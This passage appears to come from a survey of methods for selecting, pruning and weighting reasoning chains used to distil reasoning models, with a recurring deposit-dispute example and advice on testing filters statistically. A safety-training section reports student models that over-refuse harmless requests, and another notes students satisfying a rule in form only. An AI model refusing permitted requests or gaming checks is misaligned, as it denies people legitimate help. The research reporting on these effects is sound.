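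SPIRIT tends to remove filler such as "So that is our answer" first, along with sentences that restate the problem. ROSCOE's faithfulness score rewards those restatements. SPIRIT then tends to remove plans such as "Combine like terms", which seems to conflict with the finding in *Thought Anchors* that plans influence the answer more than calculations do. But the two papers may be describing different kinds of plans. "Combine like terms" describes a routine operation that the next line carries out anyway, whereas a proposal to check an answer by another method can change what the model does.

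Because SPIRIT uses average surprisal per token, a step can look expendable even though later steps depend on it. Suppose a 40-token chain has an average surprisal of 0.5, and one 10-token step in it averages 1.0. Removing that step takes away 10 of the chain's 20 units of surprisal. Even if later tokens then become harder to predict, adding 3 units in total, the average falls to 13/30, or 0.43, and perplexity falls from 1.65 to 1.54. An unexpected but decisive inference could be misjudged in this way.

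Cui and colleagues also found that, for two weaker student models, choosing steps by LLaMA3-8B's perplexity worked better than choosing them by the students' own perplexity. They suspect that a weak model's perplexity also reflects things like how well it handles mathematical notation.

### PIR: pruning only checks and detours

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, protect the main line of derivation from pruning altogether. Their method, PIR, first has Claude 3.7 Sonnet split each chain into steps. Phrase matching and the same model then sort the steps into four types: progressive reasoning, verification, trying another method, and error correction. PIR never removes progressive steps. It scores each of the others by how much its removal raises the perplexity of the known answer $a$:

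$$\text{PIR}(x_i) = \ln\frac{\text{PPL}(a \mid \text{chain without } x_i)}{\text{PPL}(a \mid \text{full chain})}$$

It then deletes a set share of these "functional" steps, starting with the lowest-scoring. The formula covers only the answer's tokens, so a step's own surprisal does not count against it, though it can in SPIRIT.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on pruned versions of s1K and of LIMO, a set of 817 chains from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average response length in tokens.

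| Training chains | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K, original | 37.9% (6,646) | 80.9% (4,542) | 60.7% (4,172) |
| s1K, functional steps removed at random | 36.7% (4,807) | 81.3% (3,654) | 58.1% (3,837) |
| s1K, pruned by SPIRIT | 37.1% (4,906) | 81.3% (3,517) | 60.1% (2,818) |
| s1K, pruned by PIR | 42.1% (4,716) | 83.1% (3,809) | 61.6% (2,472) |
| LIMO, original | 56.7% (12,497) | 91.9% (5,516) | 67.2% (7,173) |
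| LIMO, pruned by PIR | 63.3% (10,588) | 93.8% (5,235) | 71.2% (6,969) |

PIR has the best accuracy in every comparison, but its lead over random pruning on AIME is 13 more correct answers in 240 attempts at 30 problems. The shorter responses are harder to attribute to PIR's score, because training on any of the three pruned versions of s1K shortened AIME responses by more than a quarter, although each version had lost only about 4% of its tokens. Xiao and colleagues downloaded the student models trained on the original chains instead of retraining them, so differences between training runs may explain part of the drop in length.

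Removing 20% to 30% of LIMO's functional steps gave the highest accuracy on AIME, and accuracy declined with much heavier pruning. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on the pruned LIMO chains did slightly worse on AMC and wrote longer answers.

None of the four deposit chains contains a check, a second method or a correction, so PIR would leave all four unchanged, including the bad conclusion of chain C. PIR shortens chains that a developer has already accepted and does little to find bad reasoning.

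### The unit of cutting

Jiang, Li and Ferraro (2026), in *DRP*, show that the way a chain is split matters a great deal. The student writes its own chains, and GPT-4o splits them into steps that each use one mathematical skill. GPT-4o then keeps, deletes, rewrites or merges each step, and the student trains on the result. With a 7-billion-parameter student, this cut responses to grade-school problems from 917 tokens to 328 and raised accuracy from 91.7% to 94.1%. On MATH500, responses fell from 2,486 tokens to 1,781 and accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.0%.

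When GPT-4o edited sentence by sentence instead, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 89.2%. Jiang and colleagues found that it often deleted phrases such as "let me think again", which look redundant but connect one part of the argument to the next. The choice of editor also affected accuracy on MATH500, which was 88.1% with an older ChatGPT model.

A model can also prune its own chains. In *STOP*, Xu and Zhou (2026) report that this made responses 19% to 42% shorter with accuracy largely intact, and that the pruned chains departed much less from the student's usual writing than chains pruned by a teacher. Developers should inspect pruned chains whether the student or a teacher did the pruning. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) has a judge check, among other things, whether the key variables and intermediate quantities remain.

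### GRACE: scoring steps, selecting chains

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, avoid gaps by leaving the text alone. Their method has nothing to do with the score of the same name that Panigrahi and colleagues use to choose a teacher. It estimates the direction in which training on each step would push the model's weights, and compares it with the direction for the final answer and for the earlier steps:

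$$\text{score}_k = 0.7\cos(g_k, g_{\text{ans}}) + 0.3\cos(g_k, r_k)$$

Here $g_k$ is the direction for step $k$, $g_{\text{ans}}$ is the direction for the known answer, and $r_k$ is the average direction of the steps before $k$. The first step has no earlier steps, so its score depends only on the answer. The method averages the step scores over each chain and keeps the highest-scoring chains whole.

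Li and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that processes both images and text, using a large set of chains for math problems with pictures. Training on the best 20% of the chains gave 108.8% of the performance from training on all of them, averaged over ten scores, but a random 20% gave 101.4%. The researchers suggest that training on the full set makes the model forget some general visual skills, so any smaller set has an advantage. More than half of the 8.8-point gain comes from two scores on one benchmark, MathVision, where accuracy rose from 16.4% to 21.7% on a small version and from 14.7% to 17.2% on the full one.

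Removing the comparison with earlier steps from the formula gave a performance of 105.5%, while removing the comparison with the answer gave 97.5%, worse than random selection. Consistency with earlier steps, a general criterion much like coherence, helped only when added to information about the right answer.

It is less clear why the method works. The theory concerns gradients, but Li and colleagues approximate them from the model's final layer to save compute. When they used compressed gradients of the model's parameters instead, performance fell to 98.3%. Since the approximation did better than this closer measurement, it may be measuring something other than the gradients. The scoring model must also first be trained briefly on 5% of the data. Skipping that training, with the two comparisons weighted equally, lowered performance from 106.6% to 89.6%.

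### AIR: giving some steps more weight

*AIR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each step by the average rise in loss on its tokens when the model's retrieval heads are disabled. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and retrieval heads are those that specialise in copying tokens from earlier text. The researchers ranked all the attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by how reliably they copy, then disabled copying in the top 5% by making them spread their attention evenly.

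They used the scores in two ways. To weight steps, they doubled the weight of the top 20% in each chain and rescaled to keep the total the same. If chain A's five sentences were equally long, one would get a weight of 1.67 and the other four 0.83. The student still trains on the whole chain, so no steps are missing.

With chains from s1K-1.1, this raised a 32-billion-parameter student's mean accuracy over AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond from 70.6% to 76.0%. Doubling the weight of random steps gave 70.8%, so the choice of steps mattered. Choosing the steps where the model was most uncertain gave 73.8%. AIR's lead over that simpler rule was one AIME problem, nine MATH500 questions and three GPQA questions. Multiplying the weights by five or ten made the student worse. Among the settings Liu and colleagues report, the ones they adopted did best on these same benchmarks, so the final figures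 may be slightly too high.

To select whole examples, AIR scored a pool of Gemini chains and kept 1,000. A student trained on them averaged 54.8% over four benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for random selection and 56.5% for s1K, which people had helped to choose. DeepSeek-R1 then answered the selected questions afresh, and a student trained on those answers reached 67.1%, compared with 65.4% for s1K-1.1. Because the R1 chains were not scored, the second result shows that AIR can choose good questions.

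A score based on copying could favour steps that repeat the problem, such as chain C's quotation of the agreement. In the example Liu and colleagues give, the selected steps are mostly turning points and self-corrections, but one example does not rule this out.

### EDIT: comparing right and wrong chains

*Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EDIT, a method that finds important tokens by comparing correct and incorrect reasoning chains. The teacher, an early ChatGPT model, answers each question. If it is wrong, the researchers show it the right answer and have it write a corrected chain. If it is right, they prompt it to write a similar chain that goes wrong. An edit-distance algorithm, which finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, then marks where the two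 chains differ. The differences make up about 4.7% of the text.

In a closely matching but incorrect version of chain A, the clock might start on 1 March and the fourteen days end on 15 March, making the landlord late. The algorithm would mark the two dates and the verdict, where the return of the keys matters, without anyone having to write a rule about keys. This works only if the two chains share most of their wording. Chains C and D differ almost everywhere, so comparing them would mark nearly every token.

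The student first trains on all the right chains in the ordinary way. It then trains only on the marked tokens, making those in the right chain more likely, with a weight of 1, and those in the wrong chain less likely, with a weight of 0.025.

LLaMA2-7B averaged 41.8% over five benchmarks after ordinary training on the teacher's correct chains. Adding the corrected chains raised this to 44.3%, and the second stage raised it to 46.5%. On new questions from the training tasks, the corrected chains accounted for 5.5 points of the gain and the marked tokens for 1.2. The corrected chains may leak the answer, because the teacher had it when writing them. Dai and colleagues checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the reasoning supported the conclusion in 93.

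The teacher's real mistakes were more informative than invented ones. Training on 1,402 pairs built from real mistakes gave an average of 46.4%, while 3,805 pairs built by corrupting correct chains gave 46.1%.

### SCOReD: editing chains for recommendation

*SCOReD* (Shahgir, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits reasoning chains for one task, recommending items to users. Large teacher models are unusually uncertain on this task and repeatedly recheck their answers without changing them. Student models trained on the raw chains become wordy and never revise their first guess.

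SCOReD divides each chain into segments of six types and measures the untrained student's attention to each segment in a single pass. It then keeps, rewrites, fuses or prunes each segment, depending on the length of the result and how much the edit raises the student's log-probability of the right answer. Training on the edited chains shortened the student's reasoning by 27.3% compared with training on the raw chains. It also improved Recall@5, the share of relevant items that appear in the top five recommendations, by 1.9%, and NDCG, which gives more credit when relevant items rank higher, by 1.56%.

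### What each method aims at

| Method | What makes a step valuable | Uses the known answer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT | The rest of the chain is harder to predict without it | No | The text |
| PIR | The answer is harder to predict without it | Yes | The text, except the main derivation |
| GRACE | It trains the model in the same direction as the answer | Yes | Which whole chains enter the set |
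| AIR | Predicting it depends on copying from earlier text | No | The weight of steps, or which examples enter |
| EDIT | It differs between a right chain and a wrong one | Yes | The weight of tokens |
| SCOReD | It makes the answer more probable to the student | Yes | The text |

None of these methods scores a step by the task's own measure of success. Even Shahgir and colleagues choose edits by the answer's probability and measure recommendation quality only after training. The methods' information about the task comes mostly from the known answer, and some answers contain little. In Dana's case, a score based on the answer "no" is unlikely to expose chain B's miscounted date, while one based on "24 March" might.

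The categories can also build in assumptions about the task. PIR treats checks and corrections as expendable, which may suit mathematics problems where a long chain verifies the same result several times. Suppose a fifth chain about the deposit counts to 15 March and then continues: "Wait, the clock starts only when she returns the keys. So it is due on 24 March." A student most needs to learn the sentence about the keys, but PIR's phrase list includes "Wait" as a sign of verification. Removing that sentence would hardly change the probability of the answer, because the next one gives the right date. PIR could well delete it, and the student would then train on a chain in which the due date changes from 15 March to 24 March without explanation.

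## Writing criteria for one task

When the known answer is only "yes" or "no", a developer can supplement it by writing criteria for what a sound solution to the task has to establish and checking each chain against them. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how well a general judge, or a reward model trained on other subjects, would filter the chains without these criteria.

### From failures to checks

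A developer can write a task-specific filter in four stages:

1. Sample chains for many varied examples of the task and read them, including some with right answers.
2. List what a sound solution has to establish, and the faults that spoil the unsound ones.
3. Turn each item on the list into a check with a clear result.
4. Run the checks on chains that people have labelled as sound or unsound, and drop or rewrite any check that disagrees with the labels too often.

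For deposits under Dana's agreement, reading the chains would turn up chain B, which counts from the request, and chain C, which never works out a date. A sound solution has to count 14 days from the request or the return of the keys, whichever is later. An LLM judge can extract the start date and the due date from each chain, and a program can compare them with dates calculated from the facts of the case. The judge then doesn't have to decide what matters in a dispute about deposits.

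| Chain | Counts from | Due date reached | Answer | Correct entries | Faithfulness-Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 March | 24 March | No | 3 | 0.86 |
| B | 1 March | 25 March | No | 1 | 0.77 |
| C | No date | No date | Yes | 0 | 0.88 |
| D | 10 March | 24 March | No | 3 | 0.72 |

Chain C falls from first place on the general score to last on the task check, and chain D rises from last to joint first.

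A poorly worded check can reject good chains. If it required an explicit comparison of 20 March with 24 March, it would reject chain D, which leaves that comparison to the reader. If it rejected every chain that counts from the wrong date at any point, it would discard the chain that reaches 15 March and then corrects itself, so the judge should extract the last due date a chain gives. If it expected the count to start when the keys were returned, it would be wrong for a tenant who returned the keys first and wrote later. A developer who had read only Dana's case might not notice the last problem, so the labelled chains need to come from varied cases.

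### Testing candidate checks on coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has a patch for a bug. Developers usually train on runs whose patch passes the tests, but some of those runs reread the same files or get stuck on the same command for dozens of steps, and a model trained on them learns to do the same. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores successful runs with TQS, which a program can compute from the log alone.

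TQS is a weighted average of seven measures. The two with the most weight track how much the variety of characters in the tool output falls during the run and how often the agent's action matches the intention it has just stated. Others reward the agent for working on fewer files as it goes on, making its first successful edit between 20% and 50% of the way through the run, and changing its approach after an error. One measure deducts points for repeated commands, repeated errors or a run with no real edit.

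To test each candidate measure, the researchers paired a successful run with a failed run on the same task. They kept a measure only if it scored the successful run higher in more than half of the pairs and its rank correlation with run length was below 0.25. The seven measures they kept scored the successful run higher in 54% to 64% of pairs, and the combined score did so in 73%.

Several plausible measures failed. One gave credit when an agent switched to different files and soon narrowed its search or made an edit. It favoured the successful run in only 20% of pairs. A measure of consistency between thoughts, actions and results had a correlation of 0.73 with run length, so it mostly reflected the number of steps. A measure that rewarded exploring before editing passed both tests, but 99.9% of the top thousand runs it helped to select followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues dropped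 it to keep the training set varied. None of these problems was obvious from the definitions, which is a good reason to test measures before using them.

Success is only a rough proxy for sound reasoning, and TQS has to choose among runs that all succeeded. The researchers therefore had five software-engineering students compare pairs of successful runs on the same task. The students agreed with TQS on 79% of the pairs where their verdict did not depend on which run they saw first.

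### Direct comparisons with general criteria

Li and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B, each on 1,024 successful runs chosen in a different way, and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| How the 1,024 runs were chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.4% |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| At random | 24.8% |
| High TQS, with lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% |
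| Highest TQS | 27.6% |
| Highest rating from GPT-4o | 28.4% |

GPT-4o rated planning, grounding, reflection and efficiency. The descriptions of these qualities were written for coding, but the qualities would suit almost any agent. These ratings did slightly better than the score designed for this task, by only four problems. TQS beat random choice by 14 problems. If the results were independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores would be about 2.8 points, as large as that lead. The true error is probably smaller because the students attempted the same problems, but the researchers trained each student only once and could not measure variation between training runs.

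TQS has a much clearer advantage in cost. Li and colleagues estimate that rating all 258,134 runs in the collection would cost about $18,600 with GPT-4o, compared with about 10 to 20 cents of computing time with TQS. But a judge can detect differences in quality that TQS misses. For a bug in the Python tool mypy, one successful run traced an intermittent crash to a missing flag and fixed it in one line. Another run duplicated some code and left the cause of the crash in place, yet TQS scored it higher.

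A similar comparison in finance also produced a small difference. In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model on 3,000 chains that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Chinese financial exam questions. Each step's label combined the success rate of eight rollouts, a judge's opinion, and a check against financial concepts extracted from experts' written analyses. The researchers then used several reward models to choose training chains for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

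| How the chains were chosen | Accuracy on financial questions |
|---|---|
| No training | 45.3% |
| At random | 43.8% |
| Mathematics reward model (7B) | 56.5% |
| Mathematics reward model (72B) | 57.1% |
| Fin-PRM (8B) | 58.2% |

The mathematics models gained about 13 points over random choice, and training a reward model on finance added only one or two more. But Fin-PRM beat a model nine times its size, so specialised training may save compute even where it adds little accuracy.

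One of Fin-PRM's training labels also shows how a check can use expert knowledge and still miss the point. A whole chain gets a good label if

$$o + 1.5\,c > 1.25$$

where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the share of the relevant concepts that the chain mentions. A chain with a wrong answer passes if it mentions more than five sixths of the concepts. A chain with a right answer needs only more than a sixth.

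Suppose the concepts for Dana's case are the written request, the 14-day period and the return of the keys. Chain C mentions all three and scores 1.5 despite its wrong answer. Chain D mentions only the keys and also scores 1.5. Chain B mentions two concepts and scores 2.0, and chain A scores 2.5, so all four pass. The concepts are the right ones, but the label gives a chain credit for naming them, whether or not it uses them correctly. Fin-PRM's separate labels for each step might catch some of these errors.

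In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between mathematics and other subjects. They had a model answer the same question several times and used reward models to weight the votes. With 16 answers per question, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM improved on a plain majority vote by 4.8 points in mathematics, but by only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history. They then trained VersaPRM on labelled chains from 14 subjects. In law, it improved on the majority vote by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

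This experiment tested the selection of answers rather than training chains, so it does not contradict the finance result. Financial exams may also require more of the calculation that mathematics reward models can check. VersaPRM is itself fairly general. The larger model that labelled its training chains had the right answer to each question and used the same definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps for every subject. The results therefore support training a reward model on chains from the subject, but provide little evidence on whether someone has to write criteria for that subject.

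The labelling depends on those definitions and answers. Zeng and colleagues checked 30 chains that the larger model had labelled entirely correct, and agreed with 83% of the labels. When they removed the definitions and the right answers from its instructions, agreement on these chains fell to 7%. Because they removed both at once, the drop might come mostly from the missing answers.

### Removing leaked answers

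Other studies compared a task-specific filter only with no filter or with a looser version of the same filter. These comparisons can show that the filter helped, but a general criterion might have helped just as much.

One such check is for answer leakage, where a chain restates or assumes the known answer instead of deriving it. Leakage is a particular risk when a task is so hard for the teacher model that keeping only chains with correct answers would leave few. Developers may then show the teacher the answer and have it write reasoning that leads there.

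Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, did this with 18,388 case reports. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which could diagnose only 15.5% of the test cases by itself. The researchers gave it each patient's history and the confirmed diagnosis, and told it not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end. It still often wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" in the middle of its reasoning. The researchers trained one 1.5-billion-parameter student on the raw chains and another on chains from which a text-matching rule had deleted these phrases.

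The students saw only the patient's history at test time, yet the one trained on raw chains wrote such a phrase in 33.9% of its 2,000 outputs. It named the wrong disease in 89% of those, and usually gave that disease as its diagnosis. Its overall accuracy was 17.2%, compared with 19.6% for the student trained on filtered chains. The table divides the test cases by what the student trained on raw chains wrote.

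| Unfiltered student's output | Cases | Unfiltered student | Filtered student | Change in right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such phrase | 1,322 | 20.5% | 21.9% | +19 |
| Phrase with the right disease | 74 | 77.0% | 50.0% | −20 |
| Phrase with a wrong disease | 604 | 2.7% | 10.6% | +48 |

Most of the net gain of 47 diagnoses comes from cases in which the unfiltered student had invented a "ground truth" and got it wrong. Some of that gain would appear even if the filter had no effect, because a second student tends to do better on cases chosen for the first one's mistakes. The overall difference of 2.4 points doesn't have this problem, and it was statistically significant across the test cases, but Singh and colleagues trained each student only once. Absolute accuracy was also low, given that a simple word-matching search found the right disease 39% of the time.

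The rule deletes the phrase but leaves in judgments shaped by the teacher's access to the answer. In the nemaline myopathy example, the filtered chain still describes the patient's symptoms as "classic signs" of the disease, a judgment the teacher made after being given the diagnosis. A phrase filter can't check whether the symptoms justify that confidence. In the deposit example, a leaked chain might read: "The correct answer is no, so the deadline must be after 20 March." Deleting the first half would leave an unsupported conclusion, but a check for the start date would reject the whole chain.

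Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, used the known answer in the filter instead of the prompt. Their model decides whether a document supports a claim, and explains its verdict. To create training data, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a chain, a short explanation and a label for each example. After discarding examples with wrong labels, the researchers kept an explanation only if it made the right label $y$ more predictable to the student:

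$$\text{PPL}(y \mid d, c, r, e) < \text{PPL}(y \mid d, c, r)$$

Here $d$ is the document, $c$ the claim, $r$ the chain and $e$ the explanation. A third filter kept an example only if showing it to the student helped with at least five of ten varied test examples.

Of 35,554 examples, the label check removed 14,258, the explanation check 4,363 and the diversity check 5,004, leaving 11,929. The final model, which also went through reinforcement learning, scored 86.4 for its verdicts, averaged over 12 datasets, and 90.4 for its explanations, as judged by GPT-4.1. Without the explanation check, the explanation score fell by 7 points to 83.4, while the verdict score fell by only 0.6 points to 85.8.

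The formula would work unchanged for any task with labels, so only the labelled data makes this filter specific to the task. Like rationale difficulty, the filter could let through leaked answers and chains such as B, because both make the right label more predictable.

### Using a written policy as the criterion

Task-specific criteria suit safety training because the developer often has a written policy on what the model may do. *Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, was the first method to generate detailed chains from such rules, according to *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026). *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how developers create the data. They sort harmful and harmless requests into safety categories, give a strong reasoning model each request with the policies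 that apply to it, and record its chain and response. The student learns to recall and apply the policies without seeing them in its prompt.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built an open version of this method with a strict filter. They wrote policies for eight categories of harm, and DeepSeek-R1 used them to respond to 40,961 harmful requests. GPT-4o then scored each chain and response on three criteria:

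- Safety compliance: both are helpful, honest and harmless.
- Policy relevancy: the chain applies the rules that fit the request and no others.
- Reasoning accuracy: the chain is logical and coherent, and agrees with the response.

Only 2,368 examples, or 6%, got 10 out of 10 on all three. From these, the researchers chose 1,000 that covered the categories and data sources evenly. After training on this set, a 1.5-billion-parameter student gave safe responses 90.3% of the time on four safety tests, compared with 76.0% after training on 1,000 examples with middling scores. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the figures were 93.3% and 83.9%.

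The filter clearly selected better examples, but the experiment can't show which criterion was responsible. Reasoning accuracy is a general criterion, much like coherence, while policy relevancy depends on the written rules. Wang and colleagues would have had to train student models on chains selected by each criterion separately to measure its effect.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports general and policy scores separately. In its method, AIDSAFE, two agents take turns extending and correcting a chain about a request, guided by five safety policies. Another agent then removes repetitive, deceptive or policy-violating thoughts. Claude 3 Sonnet graded both these chains and chains that a single model had written in one attempt on a scale from 1 to 5. "Policy faithfulness" here means agreement with the written policy, which differs from grounding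 and causal faithfulness.

| Criterion | Single model | AIDSAFE | Increase | Share of the possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.66 | 4.68 | 0.4% | 6% |
| Coherence | 4.93 | 4.96 | 0.6% | 43% |
| Completeness | 4.86 | 4.92 | 1.2% | 43% |
| Policy faithfulness of the chain | 3.85 | 4.27 | 10.9% | 37% |

The general scores rose much less than the policy score, but they started close to the maximum. Coherence and completeness closed about the same share of their remaining gap as policy faithfulness did, so the smaller increases don't show that deliberation improved only the policy reasoning. For filtering, though, high starting scores are a problem. If nearly every chain scores close to 5 for coherence, that score can't separate good chains from bad ones, while the policy score still can.

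The difference also seems to matter in training. Students trained on the single model's chains were about as safe as those trained on AIDSAFE chains, but they refused harmless requests more often. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that these students learned an incomplete, superficial version of the policies. However, the two sets of chains were written by different methods, so this comparison doesn't test filtering one set by two criteria.

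Policy scores can also cluster near the maximum as the model that writes the chains improves, so a criterion that separates chains well at the start of a project may later stop doing so. When the researchers sampled several new chains from a student they had already trained with AIDSAFE, the best and worst had almost the same policy score. To get clearly bad examples for a later stage of training, they had to add misleading beliefs to the student's prompt.

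More recent methods are designed to reduce the work of producing safety chains. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the student write its own chains, steers it towards refusing harmful requests, and keeps the chains that a separate safety classifier accepts. The quality of the data depends on that classifier and on the student's existing safety knowledge. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains directly from a written policy, with a filter for policy-sensitive examples, so developers don't have to build a new high-quality dataset whenever the policy changes.

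### What task criteria cost

Someone who knows the task has to supply that knowledge in some form. Zhu and colleagues could extract financial concepts automatically only because experts had already written an analysis for each exam question. Wang and colleagues based their eight policies on published safety research and the usage rules of large AI companies. A developer working with an unusual contract or a company's internal rules may have no similar material to start from. Models can do part of the writing. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) generates complete policies from descriptions of a domain, but people still have to prepare the descriptions and decide whether the policies are right.

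Task-specific criteria also cover only what their writers thought of. Singh and colleagues' rule matches variations of one phrase, so it misses other ways of revealing the diagnosis. TQS relies on the log format of one agent system, and its thresholds may need adjusting for other systems. Kumarage and colleagues list using only five policies as a limitation.

A narrow criterion can create a new fault. All the requests in Wang and colleagues' dataset were harmful, so a chain could get full marks without showing that the model can recognise a harmless request. Two student models trained on this dataset responded properly to only 68.9% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Adding up to 915 harmless examples raised this to 78.1%, but lowered the rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 94.0% to 90.3%. Stricter scoring of the original chains would not have fixed the problem, because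 the pool had no harmless requests.

A student does not necessarily acquire the quality that the filter selected for. In the runs with the highest TQS, the measure of changing approach after an error averaged 0.83 out of 1. The student trained on those runs averaged only 0.19 in its own runs, lower than the 0.27 for a student trained on random runs. Other traits did carry over. The student trained on high-TQS runs took 51 steps on average, compared with 58 for the other student, and its observations were more focused.

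A student can also learn to satisfy a rule in form only. Suppose that in every deposit case used for training, the tenant returned the keys after writing to the landlord. Every selected chain would correctly start the clock when the keys were returned and would pass the check. The student could learn to write "so the clock started when the tenant returned the keys" every time, without comparing the two dates. It would then give the wrong due date when a tenant returned the keys before writing to the landlord.

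## Testing a filter before relying on it

A student model may not acquire the quality that a filter selects for, so a developer has to train students with and without the filter to find out whether it works. Many published comparisons are hard to interpret, either because the filter also changed something besides the quality of the chains or because the test was too small.

### Three training sets

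A basic test is to train a student model on each of three equal-sized sets from the same pool: the chains the filter ranks highest, a random sample, and the chains it ranks lowest. Comparing the top set with the random sample shows whether the filter does more than reduce the number of chains. If the students trained on the top and bottom sets do equally well, the score probably doesn't matter for training. If both do worse than the one trained on the random sample, selecting by score may have made the chains too alike. Ranking chains within the pool also avoids a fixed cut-off, which would keep a different share of chains in each dataset.

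A few precautions make the result more trustworthy:

- Train on each set several times with different random seeds, and redraw the random set each time.
- Use at least two students from different model families, because the same chains can suit one and not the other.
- Test on new cases of the target task and on at least one unrelated task.
- Decide in advance which comparison counts and how large a gain would justify the filter.

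With three seeds and two students, this takes 18 training runs, which is practical with sets of about 1,000 chains. For the check on Dana's keys, the new cases should include tenants who returned the keys before writing to the landlord. The unrelated task could be school arithmetic, to show whether training on deposits has damaged other skills.

### What can pass for quality

A filter usually changes how many chains the student is trained on, how long they are, which teachers generated them and how hard the questions are. Any of these changes can raise or lower the student's score.

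The amount of training data can have a very large effect. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on chains from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The student averaged 49.3% over four benchmarks after training on all the data but 65.3% after training on half, so almost any filter that discarded half of this pool might have looked successful. More often, extra chains help, and a good filter can look useless when compared with a larger unfiltered set.

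The selected and random sets can have the same number of chains but different amounts of training text. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) found in *NaturalThoughts* that favouring long responses was a hard selection method to beat. A judge that rewards thorough reasoning could therefore produce a gain just by selecting longer chains, without recognising better ones. Matching the chain lengths in the random set to those in the selected set rules out this explanation. The developer should also check the token limit in the final test, because students trained on long chains tend to write long answers that a tight limit would cut off.

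Ranking chains across the whole pool changes the difficulty of the selected questions, because some questions get cleaner chains than others. Ranking within each question avoids this, since all three training sets then contain the same questions and differ only in the chain used for each. This is better than matching the sets on a difficulty label, because a question's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. Li and colleagues, in their primer on reasoning data, recommend publishing such labels with the model, the sampling settings and the date of the estimate.

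The choice of teacher can matter more than any of this. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the conference version of the *OpenThoughts* study, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) had three teachers write chains for the same coding questions. Students trained on QwQ-32B's chains averaged 44.2% over eight benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for DeepSeek-R1's and 29.0% for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's. A filter that only learned to recognise Phi-4's style would look excellent on a mixture of the three. Most of the Rank-Surprisal Ratio's lead over random choice likewise came from favouring a good teacher.

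The pool is another confounder. In the *NaturalThoughts* experiments, a student trained on 1,000 randomly chosen chains averaged 44.7% over four benchmarks, while one trained on the hand-picked s1K set, with chains from the same teacher, averaged 44.9%. Comparing a filtered set with a well-known public dataset therefore measures the effect of the questions in each pool as well as the filter.

### How large a gain has to be

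Suppose a student solves a third of the problems on a 30-problem exam such as AIME 2024. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23}{30}} \approx 0.086$$

or 8.6 percentage points. Two extra problems raise the score by only 6.7 points. For the difference between two students on separate exams, the standard error would be about 12 points. By this standard, CaSE's small gains are weak evidence.

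Developers often ask the student each question several times and average the results. To see how much this helps, let $p_i$ be the student's chance of solving problem $i$, and let $k$ be the number of attempts at each problem. The squared standard error is then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{k}\right]$$

The first term comes from the choice of problems, and extra attempts don't change it. The second comes from chance in individual attempts, and it shrinks as $k$ grows. Suppose the student always solves five of the 30 problems, never solves 15, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other ten. The standard error is 8.6 points with one attempt per problem and 6.9 with 16, and more attempts can't bring it below 6.8.

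Repeated attempts help much more when comparing two students on the same exam, because the choice of problems affects both. If a useless filter produced a second student with the same chances on every problem, the second student would still lead by two or more problems in about a quarter of single-attempt comparisons. With 16 attempts each, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.9 points, so a two-problem lead, or 6.7 points, would be convincing for these two students on these 30 problems.

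Averaging repeated runs on a benchmark would not show that a filter's lead extends to other problems. On GPQA-Diamond, Li and colleagues averaged 24 runs and report an error of about 0.6 points. If that is the spread between runs, a rough calculation suggests that the choice of the benchmark's 198 questions adds almost 2 points more. A single pass over the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, has a standard error of less than half a point.

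Repeated attempts also don't account for differences between training runs. If a student's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across training seeds, the difference between two students trained once each has a standard error of 2.8 points, even on an exam with unlimited questions. Training each student three times and averaging the results would reduce it to 1.6 points.

### Answer filters in OpenThoughts

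Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, and their tests of answer filters are unusually well controlled. They generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. They compared each filtered set with a random 31,600 answers and with all 63,200. The table gives results for students trained on mathematics chains, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

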